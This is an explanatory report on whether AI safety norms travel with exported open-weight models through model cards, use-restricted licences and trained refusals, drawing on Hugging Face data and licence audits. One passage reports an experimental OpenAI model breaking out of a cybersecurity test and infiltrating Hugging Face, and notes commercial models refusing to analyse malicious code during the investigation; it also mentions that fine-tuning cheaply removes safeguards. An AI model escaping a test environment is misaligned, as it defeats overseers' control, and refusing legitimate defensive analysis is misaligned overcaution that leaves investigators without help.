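# Do AI safety norms travel with exported models, or only through treaties?

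## What is exported, and how a safety norm could travel with it

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about what a model should refuse, who may use it for what, and what its makers and users should test and disclose. Many of these norms took shape inside the organisations that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of those organisations are in the United States and China. Governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere rarely have the money to train such a model from scratch, so they build on one from abroad. People disagree about whether the norms come with the model or states have to agree on them separately.

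In a hypothetical case, a health ministry in a country that trains no large models wants nurses in rural clinics to have an assistant that answers in the national language. It chooses a model from a foreign company. The company is the releaser, the organisation that trains a model and makes it available. The ministry is the adopter, meaning whoever deploys or modifies a released model.

### Weights and hosted access

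The company is offering the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that encodes what the model learned in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and change it.

The company may keep the weights and sell hosted access. The nurses' questions then go to the company's servers, where it can monitor, limit or end the use. It will usually have an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, which binds the ministry only through a contract or licence. Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the company can also tighten its safeguards later as new risks appear.

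The company may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The ministry can then run it on its own machines and keep patient records at home. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) lists control over one's own data, low cost and freedom to adapt among the attractions of such models. But nobody can recall a published model, and according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), users can undo its built-in safeguards at little expense.

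Hosted access holds an adopter to the operator's norms only while the adopter keeps using the service. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then switched to a Chinese open-weight model.

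### Four kinds of descendant

The ministry will hardly use the download as it comes. It has four ways of making a new model from it.

- **Further training**, or fine-tuning. The ministry collects some thousands of nurses' questions with good answers and trains the model on them, which shifts the weights slightly. Özcan and colleagues warn that even harmless training of this sort can weaken safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage.
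- **Merging.** The ministry combines its model with someone else's medical version of the same parent, in the simplest case by averaging. Where one model has a weight of 0.2 and the other 0.6, the merged model gets 0.4.
- **Compression.** To fit the model on a clinic's laptop, the ministry stores each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight in place of 16 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size.
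- **Distillation.** The ministry puts a hundred thousand questions to the foreign model and trains a different, smaller model on the outputs.

Further training, merging and compression all start from a copy of the weights, and their products are called derivatives. Distillation does not require a copy of the weights, so it also works through hosted access. It can leave no visible record of the parent model. Hugging Face records parentage through a tag on the model's page, so a count of a model's derivatives leaves out any whose uploader did not name that model as a parent.

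### Text, behaviour and practice

Three different things could reach the ministry, and it is easy to run them together.

A safety norm could travel with a model as text, in its model card and licence. A model card is a document published with the model that describes its uses, limits, tests and risks. A use-restricted licence allows copying and modification but forbids listed uses, and requires adopters to pass those bans on to later users. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows almost any use. Meinhardt and colleagues describe Chinese developers moving towards permissive licences in 2025, which leaves adopters with fewer conditions to follow.

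A safety norm can also travel in the model's behaviour, above all in its default refusals, the trained tendency to decline certain requests without the adopter having to configure anything. Because this tendency is in the weights, it arrives whether or not the ministry reads the documentation.

The last is practice, meaning what the adopter's own staff do, such as running safety tests before launch or installing a guard model (a separate model that screens another model's inputs or outputs). Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face whom Hall interviewed, thinks safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including the permissions given to an AI agent. Downloading a testing tool along with a model doesn't give staff the habit of using it.

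Each of these can end up inherited, discarded or replaced.

| | Inherited | Discarded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The ministry republishes the releaser's card and licence terms | It publishes its version with a blank card | It writes a new card to the national health service's rules |
| Behaviour | The assistant still declines to explain how to make a nerve agent | Further training wears that refusal away | The ministry trains in its own rule on which drug questions go to a doctor |
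| Practice | Staff rerun the releaser's safety tests on the new version | Nobody tests the new version | Clinicians test it against national guidelines |

Outcomes can differ even within a single row. On Hugging Face, the page for githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT*, a further-trained version of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows an Apache 2.0 licence label above an empty model card. The upload is obscure, with four downloads in a month, so it shows that such a mismatch is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

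### Telling inheritance from coincidence

Suppose the foreign parent declines 90 of 100 dangerous requests and the ministry's version declines 55. (All the numbers here are invented.) It would be wrong to credit the parent with all 55, since almost any recent chatbot declines some such requests. The comparison needs a control, an unrelated model of similar size and age. Say the control declines 20. The retained share is the part of the difference between parent and control that is still present in the derivative:

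retained share = (derivative − control) / (parent − control) = (55 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 0.5

The derivative has kept half of the difference in refusals between the parent and the control. A result of 0 means that the derivative refuses as much as the control, and 1 means that it refuses as much as the parent. The result can fall below 0 if the derivative refuses less than the control, or rise above 1 if it refuses more than the parent.

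The retained share depends heavily on the choice of control. Suppose the ministry also trains its own refusals into the assistant, which now declines 80. Measured against the untouched control, the retained share is 60/70, or 0.86, which looks like strong inheritance. But if the control gets the same ministry training and declines 75, the share falls to 5/15, or 0.33, because most of the refusals came from that training. The measure also becomes useless when parent and control behave alike, because the denominator shrinks towards zero. And because the share is an average, 0.5 could mean that every refusal has weakened, or that the refusals about weapons are intact and those about medicines have gone.

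Tracing texts and practices requires cruder methods. Two model cards with a "Limitations" heading may both follow a common template, but a shared odd sentence or mistake suggests copying. For a safety test, it helps to know whether the adopter ran it before the foreign model arrived and whether domestic law required it anyway.

Many declarations are voluntary commitments, public promises by a company or state that carry no legal penalty for breaking them. Because declarations have no parent model to compare with, a fair test of their effect compares signatories with non-signatories, before and after signing. If 4 of 10 signatories published safety tests before signing and 7 did afterwards, signing seems to have changed the conduct of three. But if non-signatories went from 2 of 10 to 4 over the same period, two of those three would probably have changed anyway. Even the third may not be due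 to the declaration, because those who sign tend to be those who already meant to act. A declaration may also shame non-signatories into better conduct, in which case the comparison would understate its effect.

### Who exports and who adopts

Open-weight models now come mostly from China, according to the available counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

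Derivatives are the better guide here, since each one is a model that somebody has changed. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base of 39% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand put its share of new derivatives at 40% or more from May 2025 onwards and at 69% in February 2026, when all Chinese bases together had 70%. Meta's Llama, the leading American family, had fallen to 11% by then, from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Tallies exclude different models (Lambert and Brand drop those with five downloads or fewer, for instance), so it is more certain that Qwen's share rose than by how much.

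Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to its report as quoted by Constellation Research. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news item on the platform's autumn figures, put the number above 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba told reporters of 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face had recorded 2.045 billion downloads for the year so far, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Fortune (2026) reported 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta.

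None of these figures measures use. An automated script that fetches a file every night adds a download each time, while a ministry that copies a model to its own servers and puts it in every clinic in the country adds only one. Use of hosted models is not counted. Downloads are also concentrated in a few repositories. According to summer figures in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. The choices of a few releasers therefore matter far more than the number of models suggests.

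South Korea is the best-documented adopter. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. It found that 49.3% were based on Chinese models, 35.9% on American models and 14.9% on Korean models (Lee, 2026, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*). The Chinese share had been 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*). Yet when the think tank surveyed 102 Korean companies, none said it was using Chinese AI services (李 and 唐, 2026, *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模*). The two results can both be right, since the first covers developers' experiments and the second covers companies' formal purchases. Some firms may also not know which models underlie the services they use.

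The United States is an adopter too. 华尔街见闻 reports that Hugging Face found most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Many were only compressed, converted to another format or tuned for particular chips, which gives an adopter little occasion to reconsider what the original model refuses to do.

Governments could still change the pattern. The US government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The Next Web reports that the Chinese government has been considering limits on overseas access to China's best models.

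### Two rival claims

Some argue that whoever supplies the models sets the norms. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* puts this most plainly, saying that the country whose models become the world's building blocks will "exercise enduring influence over security, standards, interoperability, and trust". *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that because the United States leads in safety research and has an estimated three-quarters of the world's computing capacity, it could develop safeguards that are hard to remove and spread them quickly through new releases. If the United States stays out of open-weight models, Hedlin expects China to distribute more dangerous models instead. The American AI Exports Program, a federal scheme for selling packages of American AI abroad, is based on a similar hope.

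The problem for this camp is that supplying a model doesn't necessarily give the supplier control over how it is used. Hedlin himself says that users can often remove today's guardrails easily, so his argument depends on sturdier ones that researchers have yet to perfect. The Just Security essay predicts that adopters will adapt open models to their own languages and legal frameworks, which would mean replacing the supplier's norms as much as inheriting them. China is the leading supplier on present figures, and its models may carry political content rules as well as refusals of weapons-related requests.

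The other camp holds that only agreements between states can spread safety norms. Its main premises come from Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They argue that one company can release, with minimal testing, a model that another judges too dangerous to publish. They add that company safety frameworks are voluntary and that outsiders cannot check them. They conclude that without common standards, even well-meant efforts by individual developers may not be enough. They do not claim that only agreements between states can work, and their proposals give developers and standard-setters plenty to do alongside governments.

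The record is awkward for this camp. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 ended with a declaration that had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Özcan and colleagues say the summit produced no common approach to the safety of advanced AI. An agreement also comes too late to recall weights that are already on a ministry's servers, so it has to influence the ministry's conduct or the next release.

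The two claims are less opposed than they sound. Hedlin thinks American open-weight models would make a safety agreement with China easier to reach, because both governments would then be giving up comparable things. But the claims lead to different predictions. If suppliers set the norms, the ministry's assistant should resemble its foreign parent model more than a suitable control does, even where no treaty or law requires it. If agreements set them, the ministry's conduct should change when its government signs an agreement or passes a law, whichever country the weights came from.

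## Model cards: the format spreads, the safety content thins

Model cards are the easiest part of an exported model to track, because anyone can read them. They also offer a first test of whether safety norms travel with models or only through treaties, since developers in the United States, China and elsewhere began publishing them without a treaty.

### From a two-page record to a README file

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to every model they release. The paper, written mostly by Google employees and presented at a conference in January 2019, responded to failures such as face analysis software that made more errors on darker-skinned women.

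"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its main aim is to have developers report test results separately for different groups of people. One sample card describes a smile detector. When the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, which an overall score would have hidden. The card also warns against using the detector to recognise emotions. The sample cards don't cover refusals, because the models they describe only classified photographs and comments.

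Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon. They also wanted a new card with each release, because a model's performance can change between versions. In their other sample, a detector of toxic comments, version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better.

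Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, which built the card into its website, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. There, the card is the README file shown on a model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide for uploaders, the file has a block of labels at the top (licence, language, parent model) and free text below. Many software libraries fill in some of the labels automatically during upload.

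In 2022 Hugging Face published an updated template and a guide to using it. The *Annotated Model Card Template* includes a section on "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". Assessing child safety, intimate imagery, privacy and violence is optional, and so is naming the parent model. The prompts do not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. The guide still recommends separate results for different groups, but notes that uploaders mostly report overall benchmark scores. So reporting results by group, the practice Mitchell and colleagues cared about most, had already weakened by the time their format became standard. In Hugging Face's user studies, readers turned to the risks section second, but writers found it the hardest to write, which may be one reason safety text is scarce.

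*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 cards before the EU's documentation duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so law does not explain how the format caught on. This counts against the view that norms need an agreement between states to spread. It is weaker evidence that model exporters set the norms, because the format came from a website and its upload tools, which both Chinese and American developers use.

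### Parents and children

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and the text of every available model card. About 67% of the models had a card. The median card was about 238 words long, and the shortest had 11 characters.

They matched children with parents by the parent label that uploaders fill in, and did not compare weights. This method misses unlabelled derivatives and treats two sizes of Qwen1.5 as unrelated, because Alibaba published them as separate base models. Almost every model with a declared relative had a card, but this is partly a result of the method. The label is part of the card file, so a child without the file would not normally be identified as a child.

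When a parent model and its derivative both had cards, the parent's was about twice as long on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model), but not in those of merged or compressed models. They infer that particular software packages produce the phrases.

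Children's cards are shorter than their parents' but still longer, on average, than cards on the site as a whole. A difference of 5,000 characters and a ratio of two imply averages of around 10,000 characters for parents and 5,000 for children, while the average over all cards was 3,576. A few popular models with very long cards could also account for much of the difference, because an average over pairs counts a parent once for each of its children.

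A card's length is only a rough measure of its safety content. Suppose, for illustration, that the foreign model the health ministry adopted has a card of 10,000 characters, of which 2,000 concern risks and the rest cover benchmarks and installation. If the ministry keeps only the 2,000 characters on risks, its card is 80% shorter but has lost no safety content, whereas if it keeps only 5,000 characters of installation instructions, its card is 50% shorter and has lost all of it.

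*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 60% listed unsuitable uses. The cards also shared little structure, with 947 different section names among them, including 97 for usage information. Taken together with the study by Laufer and colleagues, these results make it a reasonable guess that derivatives lose safety text in particular, but neither study measured this. Mamirov and colleagues did not match derivatives with their parent models, and Laufer and colleagues did not measure safety passages.

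Laufer and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, both in their labels and in their cards. If each adopter had copied the parent's text and made random changes, the models would have resembled the parent more than each other. Adopters seem to change things in the same direction (they also tend to loosen the licence), and shared upload tools are a plausible cause. If so, the card text for many derivatives comes mostly from the software rather than the releaser.

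### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae and colleagues surveyed the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They found that 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 376 (75.2%) had what they call safety-specific fields, and 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy.

The middle figure is probably too high. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords based on a risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and some of the keywords are very broad. Their category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" would count. They report 256 models in that category, and it is hard to believe that so many cards discuss such weapons. The search could also miss warnings written in Chinese or placed in a separate technical report.

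Chae and colleagues found that acceptable use policies covered 21.2% of their sample. They did not count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because the company's model cards and licences do not refer to it. Including Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, would raise the share to 40.4%. The lower figure is the relevant one for an adopter who reads only the card.

The amount of safety content in a card depended mainly on who wrote it. Meta's and Google's cards contained the most safety keywords, while Qwen's mostly had low counts. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. All 500 models are popular, so this doesn't rule out a difference between them and the less popular majority. *What's documented in AI?* found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which suggests that users value having a card, but they don't seem to reward its safety content.

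Qwen is by far the most popular base for derivative models in Lambert and Brand's counts, but its model cards contain comparatively little safety text for those derivatives to carry over. An American developer with a fuller card provides more of this text, but fewer models are built on its releases.

Chae and colleagues object to the content as well as the quantity. A typical card states only that the model "may generate harmful content", which an adopter cannot check because almost any outcome is compatible with it. Their proposed template has fields for the refusal rate on direct harmful requests, results for role-play and for gradual escalation over several turns, the size of the test set, the date, and whether a person or another model judged the answers. With those details, the ministry could run the same test on its nurses' assistant and compare the refusal rates.

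Their second complaint is that a developer may distil a model from another one, or use another model to grade its answers, without disclosing it. An adopter then cannot tell whose refusals and blind spots the model has picked up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives a disputed example. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling its model Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, adopters of the Chinese model may be getting some undocumented behaviour from an American one.

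### What recent releases report

DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 were among the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro two points behind the open-weight leaders in April. Kimi K3 ranked third among all models on the same firm's tests in July, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). DeepSeek replaced its April preview with a newer version in August (NVIDIA, 2026), and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

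The model card that DeepSeek (2026) published for V4 has sections on architecture, distribution, use and training data. It contains no safety tests, so anyone who adopts the model has none to repeat. It describes the intended use as "everyday use", such as answering questions and general agent tasks. The row for the acceptable use policy refers customers of the hosted service to DeepSeek's terms of service, but for people who download the weights it lists only the permissive MIT licence.

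NVIDIA (2026), the American chipmaker, publishes its own card for Kimi K3 and links to Moonshot's. NVIDIA's card lists results on ten capability benchmarks and none on safety. The capability results are fairly easy to repeat in principle, because the card names the benchmarks and gives the reasoning effort and sampling settings, but the tests ran on eight GB300 chips, which few health ministries have. The card describes the training and testing data as "undisclosed" and makes users responsible for adding guardrails. Since NVIDIA reports only selected results, Moonshot's original may contain safety tests that NVIDIA left out, and an adopter who read only NVIDIA's page would not know about them.

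Western model cards can cover safety more fully. Mamirov and colleagues describe the card for Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025, as giving prominence to safeguards and critical risks. But Özcan and colleagues complain that Meta released those models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, so a fuller card doesn't guarantee better evidence. Llama 4 and the two Chinese models were also released a year apart, and three models are too few to separate the effects of nationality and company habit. Chae and colleagues' larger sample points to company habit.

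Outsiders can fill some of the gap. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's model for misaligned behaviour, honesty, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge, compared it with models including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and linked to the logs. Agarwal ran the model both on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning and the provider's filter on, and from the published weights on another host, with both off. The second set-up is closer to what adopters of the weights would face if they added no filter. The host, reasoning and filter all changed at once, so the audit can't show which of them caused any difference between the two set-ups. Still, it shows that a small organisation can test a model whose developer has reported little, and an adopter could do the same.

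### When the parent's card is one click away

The missing safety content may not matter much. Hugging Face displays the declared parent on a derivative's page, so anyone who wants the full card can click through to it. Readers who follow the link also see the releaser's later corrections, which they might not see in a copy. And if the ministry has only compressed the model to fit on a laptop, a complete new card would mostly repeat the old one.

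However, the link helps only if the uploader declares the parent, which is optional, and the parent's card contains something useful. The DeepSeek V4 document, for example, reports no safety tests. Some family trees on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep, according to Laufer and colleagues, and few people will click through that many pages to find out what the original developer tested.

A more basic difficulty is that the parent's test results describe only the parent model. Further training can weaken safeguards by accident, as Özcan and colleagues warned, so a refusal rate measured before the ministry's training may be wrong afterwards. Chae and colleagues' template allows a derivative's card to refer to the parent's card, but they also state that safety properties do not automatically transfer, and they recommend at least spot checks after any fine-tuning. The ministry can learn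 from the parent's card what the releaser intended and tested, but it needs a new test to find out whether the nurses' assistant still behaves that way.

It is unknown whether thin cards lead to harm. Laufer and colleagues counted characters and Chae and colleagues counted keywords, but neither team observed whether adopters read the cards or what they did afterward. The nearest evidence comes from Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, who found that documenting risks was strongly associated with evaluating the model in 7,902 Hugging Face projects. A missing risks section may therefore indicate that tests weren't run. But the association doesn't show that writing the section would lead anyone to run them. High performers on the site's largest competitive leaderboard were also less accountable, which is discouraging because adopters often choose models by their scores.

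## Usage licences: how a ban on certain uses is meant to be passed on

Adopters can ignore the advice in a model card. A use-restricted licence is supposed to be stronger, because anyone who passes the model on must also pass on its bans. If this worked, a company in California could limit how a clinic on another continent uses its model without a treaty.

### Three passing-on clauses

The Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, are a family of use-restricted licences. One came with BLOOM, a language model built by the open research project BigScience. BigScience (2022) adapted BLOOM's licence into the Open RAIL-M, which any developer can apply to any model. Large companies wrote their own use-restricted licences. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) covers one generation of its Llama models, and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover its open-weight Gemma models released before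 Gemma 4.

| | Open RAIL-M | Llama 3.2 | Gemma before version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adopter must copy | The licence and existing notices, plus a note on changed files | The agreement and a notice file, plus a "Built with Llama" label | The terms and a notice file, plus a note on changed files |
| Whom it must bind | Its own users, through its own agreements | Nobody by separate contract, since using the model counts as acceptance | Later users, through its own agreements |
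| Models distilled from the outputs | Same bans apply | Name must begin with "Llama" | Same bans apply |
| What ends the licence | No general termination clause | Meta may end it after a breach, and the adopter must then delete the model | Google may end it after a breach, and the adopter must then delete the model and all derivatives |

Suppose the health ministry builds its nurses' assistant on a model under the Open RAIL-M and supplies it to a group of hospitals. The ministry can choose most of the terms, but it must include the bans on certain uses as "an enforceable provision". It must also tell the hospitals about the bans and require them to comply. If the hospitals pass the assistant on to a network of clinics, the hospitals take on the same duties. The ministry's duties apply even if it keeps the weights and lets the hospitals use the assistant through a website, because the licence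 counts hosting as distribution.

The ministry should first read the list of banned uses. The Open RAIL-M has thirteen, including harassment, impersonation and predicting who will commit a crime. Another is "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", which probably rules out the nurses' assistant. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post by people who worked on the licence, suggests that adopters ask the releaser for an exception if their project is harmless but banned.

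Meta's clause instead requires the ministry to give the hospitals a copy of Meta's agreement, which is supposed to bind them directly to Meta as soon as they use the model. The agreement incorporates by reference a separate acceptable use policy on Meta's website, which lists the banned uses. Google's terms combine both methods, so a hospital would be obliged to both Google and the ministry to follow the same restrictions.

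The licences also differ in what happens after a breach. Meta and Google can order an adopter to delete the model. Under the Open RAIL-M, the copyright permission is "irrevocable", and the only termination clause ends the patent licence of an adopter who sues over patents, so a releaser would presumably have to argue that the permission never covered the banned use.

A later RAIL from BigCode, the project behind the code-writing model StarCoder, is more flexible about wording, letting adopters substitute their own restrictions if these achieve the same purpose. It is stricter about documentation, requiring anyone who shares a modified version to document the changes to "the same or better quality". If adopters followed that clause, a modified model's card would be at least as detailed as the original's.

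### How often the terms survive

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence data for 1.6 million models and traced the popular ones into about 136,000 projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They searched Python files for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, and checked that each program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. Then they compared the model's licence with the licences in the project.

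The model's licence conflicted with the project's in 128,568 of 362,424 links (35.5%), nearly always because the model had restrictive terms and the project had only permissive ones. Only 0.4% of the links from models with use-restricting licences led to a project whose licence was also in that category.

The first figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The same links produce a conflict rate of 3.2% under a compatibility table from the European Commission and 1.1% under one from earlier researchers. Jewitt and colleagues fairly object that those tables were made for ordinary software and leave out use restrictions, but their own rule may be too strict. A project that loads a model by name usually contains a line of code that fetches the weights from Hugging Face, not the weights themselves. Its MIT licence then covers the programmer's code, and whoever runs the program gets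 the model from Hugging Face on the releaser's terms. Many of the 128,568 conflicts may therefore break no agreement. They still make the ban less likely to spread, because the person using the finished application is unlikely ever to see it.

Laufer and colleagues looked at an earlier step, from one model to another on Hugging Face. Of 320,065 parent-child pairs, 15% had different licences. To find the direction of change, they put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes followed it. Gemma's terms came first, and most of the Llama licences and two of the RAILs came early. The last eight were permissive, copyleft or Creative Commons licences, except for one more RAIL (copyleft means that modified versions must stay under the same terms). When the child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often labelled Apache 2.0 or MIT.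 The 84% also includes changes from MIT to Apache 2.0, which lift no restrictions on use.

Why 15% in one study and 35.5% in the other? Partly it is a matter of what each team counted. Laufer and colleagues included every pair, and Apache 2.0 and MIT make up over 60% of the licences reported on Hugging Face, so many of the children had no restriction to lose. Imagine 100 pairs in which 70 parents are permissive and 30 are restricted. If 5 children of the permissive parents change licence and 10 children of the restricted ones do, the overall rate is 15%, but a third of the restricted parents' children have changed. (These numbers are invented, and the real split could be milder or worse.)

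The two steps also differ in what the developer does. Someone who uploads a modified Gemma as Apache 2.0 has changed the licence label on the model itself, apparently against Google's terms, while a developer who puts an MIT licence on a GitHub project may never have thought about the licence of the model it uses.

In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) report that more than half of the language models they examined on Hugging Face had no licence label. To test whether these gaps skewed the results on licence incompatibility, they trained a classifier to fill them in from each model's configuration file and tags. The share of licence patterns (sequences of licences down a model's family tree) with an incompatibility rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%. Moves from an AI-specific restricted licence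 to an ordinary one accounted for 19.3% of the incompatibilities. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 15% because they are based on counts of patterns.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found that use-restricting licences carried over from model to application in 4.2% of cases. In a typical example, 314 of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a recognisable licence did not keep its category of licence. The earlier study's figure was 0.4%, but the rise is not evidence of improvement, because the follow-up covered only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

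Copyleft licences, which also ask adopters to pass terms on, are passed on much more often. They were kept at the same step in 39% of cases in the follow-up and 25.3% in the 2025 study. Some of that is coincidence, since many programmers choose copyleft anyway, but only 6.3% of all licence labels in the 2025 projects were copyleft. For use-restricting licences the corresponding figures are 0.4% and 0.2%, so there is little sign of inheritance. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the difference to decades of tools and habits for handling copyleft in software. If they are right, clauses that require terms to be passed on can work, but programmers need to know about them and have software that checks for them.

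None of these studies observed what people did with the models, so they don't show whether applications that kept a ban on harassment are used for less of it than applications that lost the ban. A company could also put the bans in the terms of service on its website, where a scan of its code would miss them. If Meta and Google are right that using a model amounts to accepting their terms, users are bound by those terms even when the label is missing. To learn whether the bans change conduct, researchers would have to compare what people do with restricted and unrestricted models of similar ability.

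### Terms that vanish for no one's benefit

A third audit makes it less likely that these losses come from adopters escaping rules they dislike. Permissive licences require little, mainly that anyone who redistributes the work include the licence text and the copyright notice. An adopter gains nothing by leaving these out and may weaken its legal position.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (another permissive licence). The full licence text was missing from 95.8% of them. Only 3.2% had both the text and a notice naming a copyright holder, compared with 74.2% of the applications built on them. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven (1.5%) had both.

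Applications rarely included the model's notice, even when they used one of the few models whose notices were complete. The team found the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%.

Jewitt and colleagues suspect that licence terms get lost because of how the websites are designed. On GitHub, a project is a list of files, and people expect one to be called LICENSE. On Hugging Face, the uploader picks a licence as a label in the model card and usually doesn't include the text. This makes the adopters look more careless than defiant, which is a little encouraging, since a platform could copy the parent model's terms automatically. But it also means that a ban on dangerous uses depends on the same neglected paperwork as a copyright notice.

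### Could a releaser enforce the ban?

A copyright licence permits something that copyright law would otherwise forbid. It is doubtful that copyright covers weights, because it requires a human author and a training program sets the weights. Chae and colleagues report that no precedent settles the question, but they think protection is unlikely. Without copyright, the ministry would not need permission to copy the model, and the releaser would have to rely on a contract, which generally binds only those who agreed to it.

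It can also be hard to show that a user agreed to the terms. Clicking "I Accept" is decent evidence. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* also treats anyone who accesses or uses the model as having agreed, but this is weaker evidence. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that sit behind a link and that users had no notice of. Relabelling makes the problem worse, because a hospital that downloads a Gemma derivative marked Apache 2.0 has not agreed to Google's bans and may have no way of knowing about them.

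Some releasers undermine their own usage policies by choosing a licence that doesn't require users to follow them. Alibaba publishes a list of banned uses for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0. That licence grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions for redistribution, which don't include obeying a separate policy. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides the policy. If a releaser added the bans to the licence, the model would no longer be open source under the Open Source Initiative's accepted definition, which doesn't allow licences to exclude fields of use. The RAIL Initiative accepts that its own licences don't meet that definition.

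In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) points out that the licence requires an adopter to make the bans enforceable but doesn't specify who may or must enforce them. In his example, BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass Mitchell online. He cannot tell whether he or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

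Even a perfectly drafted licence is of little use to a releaser who can't detect a breach, and the releaser of downloadable weights usually doesn't know who is running them. The Open RAIL-M and the Gemma terms both reserve a right to restrict use remotely, but that right has little effect on a file stored on a ministry's own machines. Meta and Google would also have to sue in California, whose courts have limited power over a foreign government.

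Chae and colleagues and the three audits by Jewitt and colleagues mention no case of a releaser enforcing a use restriction against an adopter. The lawsuits they discuss are about ordinary software, website terms and copyrighted training material. Such cases may still exist, since a warning letter or a quiet settlement would leave little trace. Licence conditions can be enforced for ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues recount that a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange in 2024 for violating a copyleft licence.

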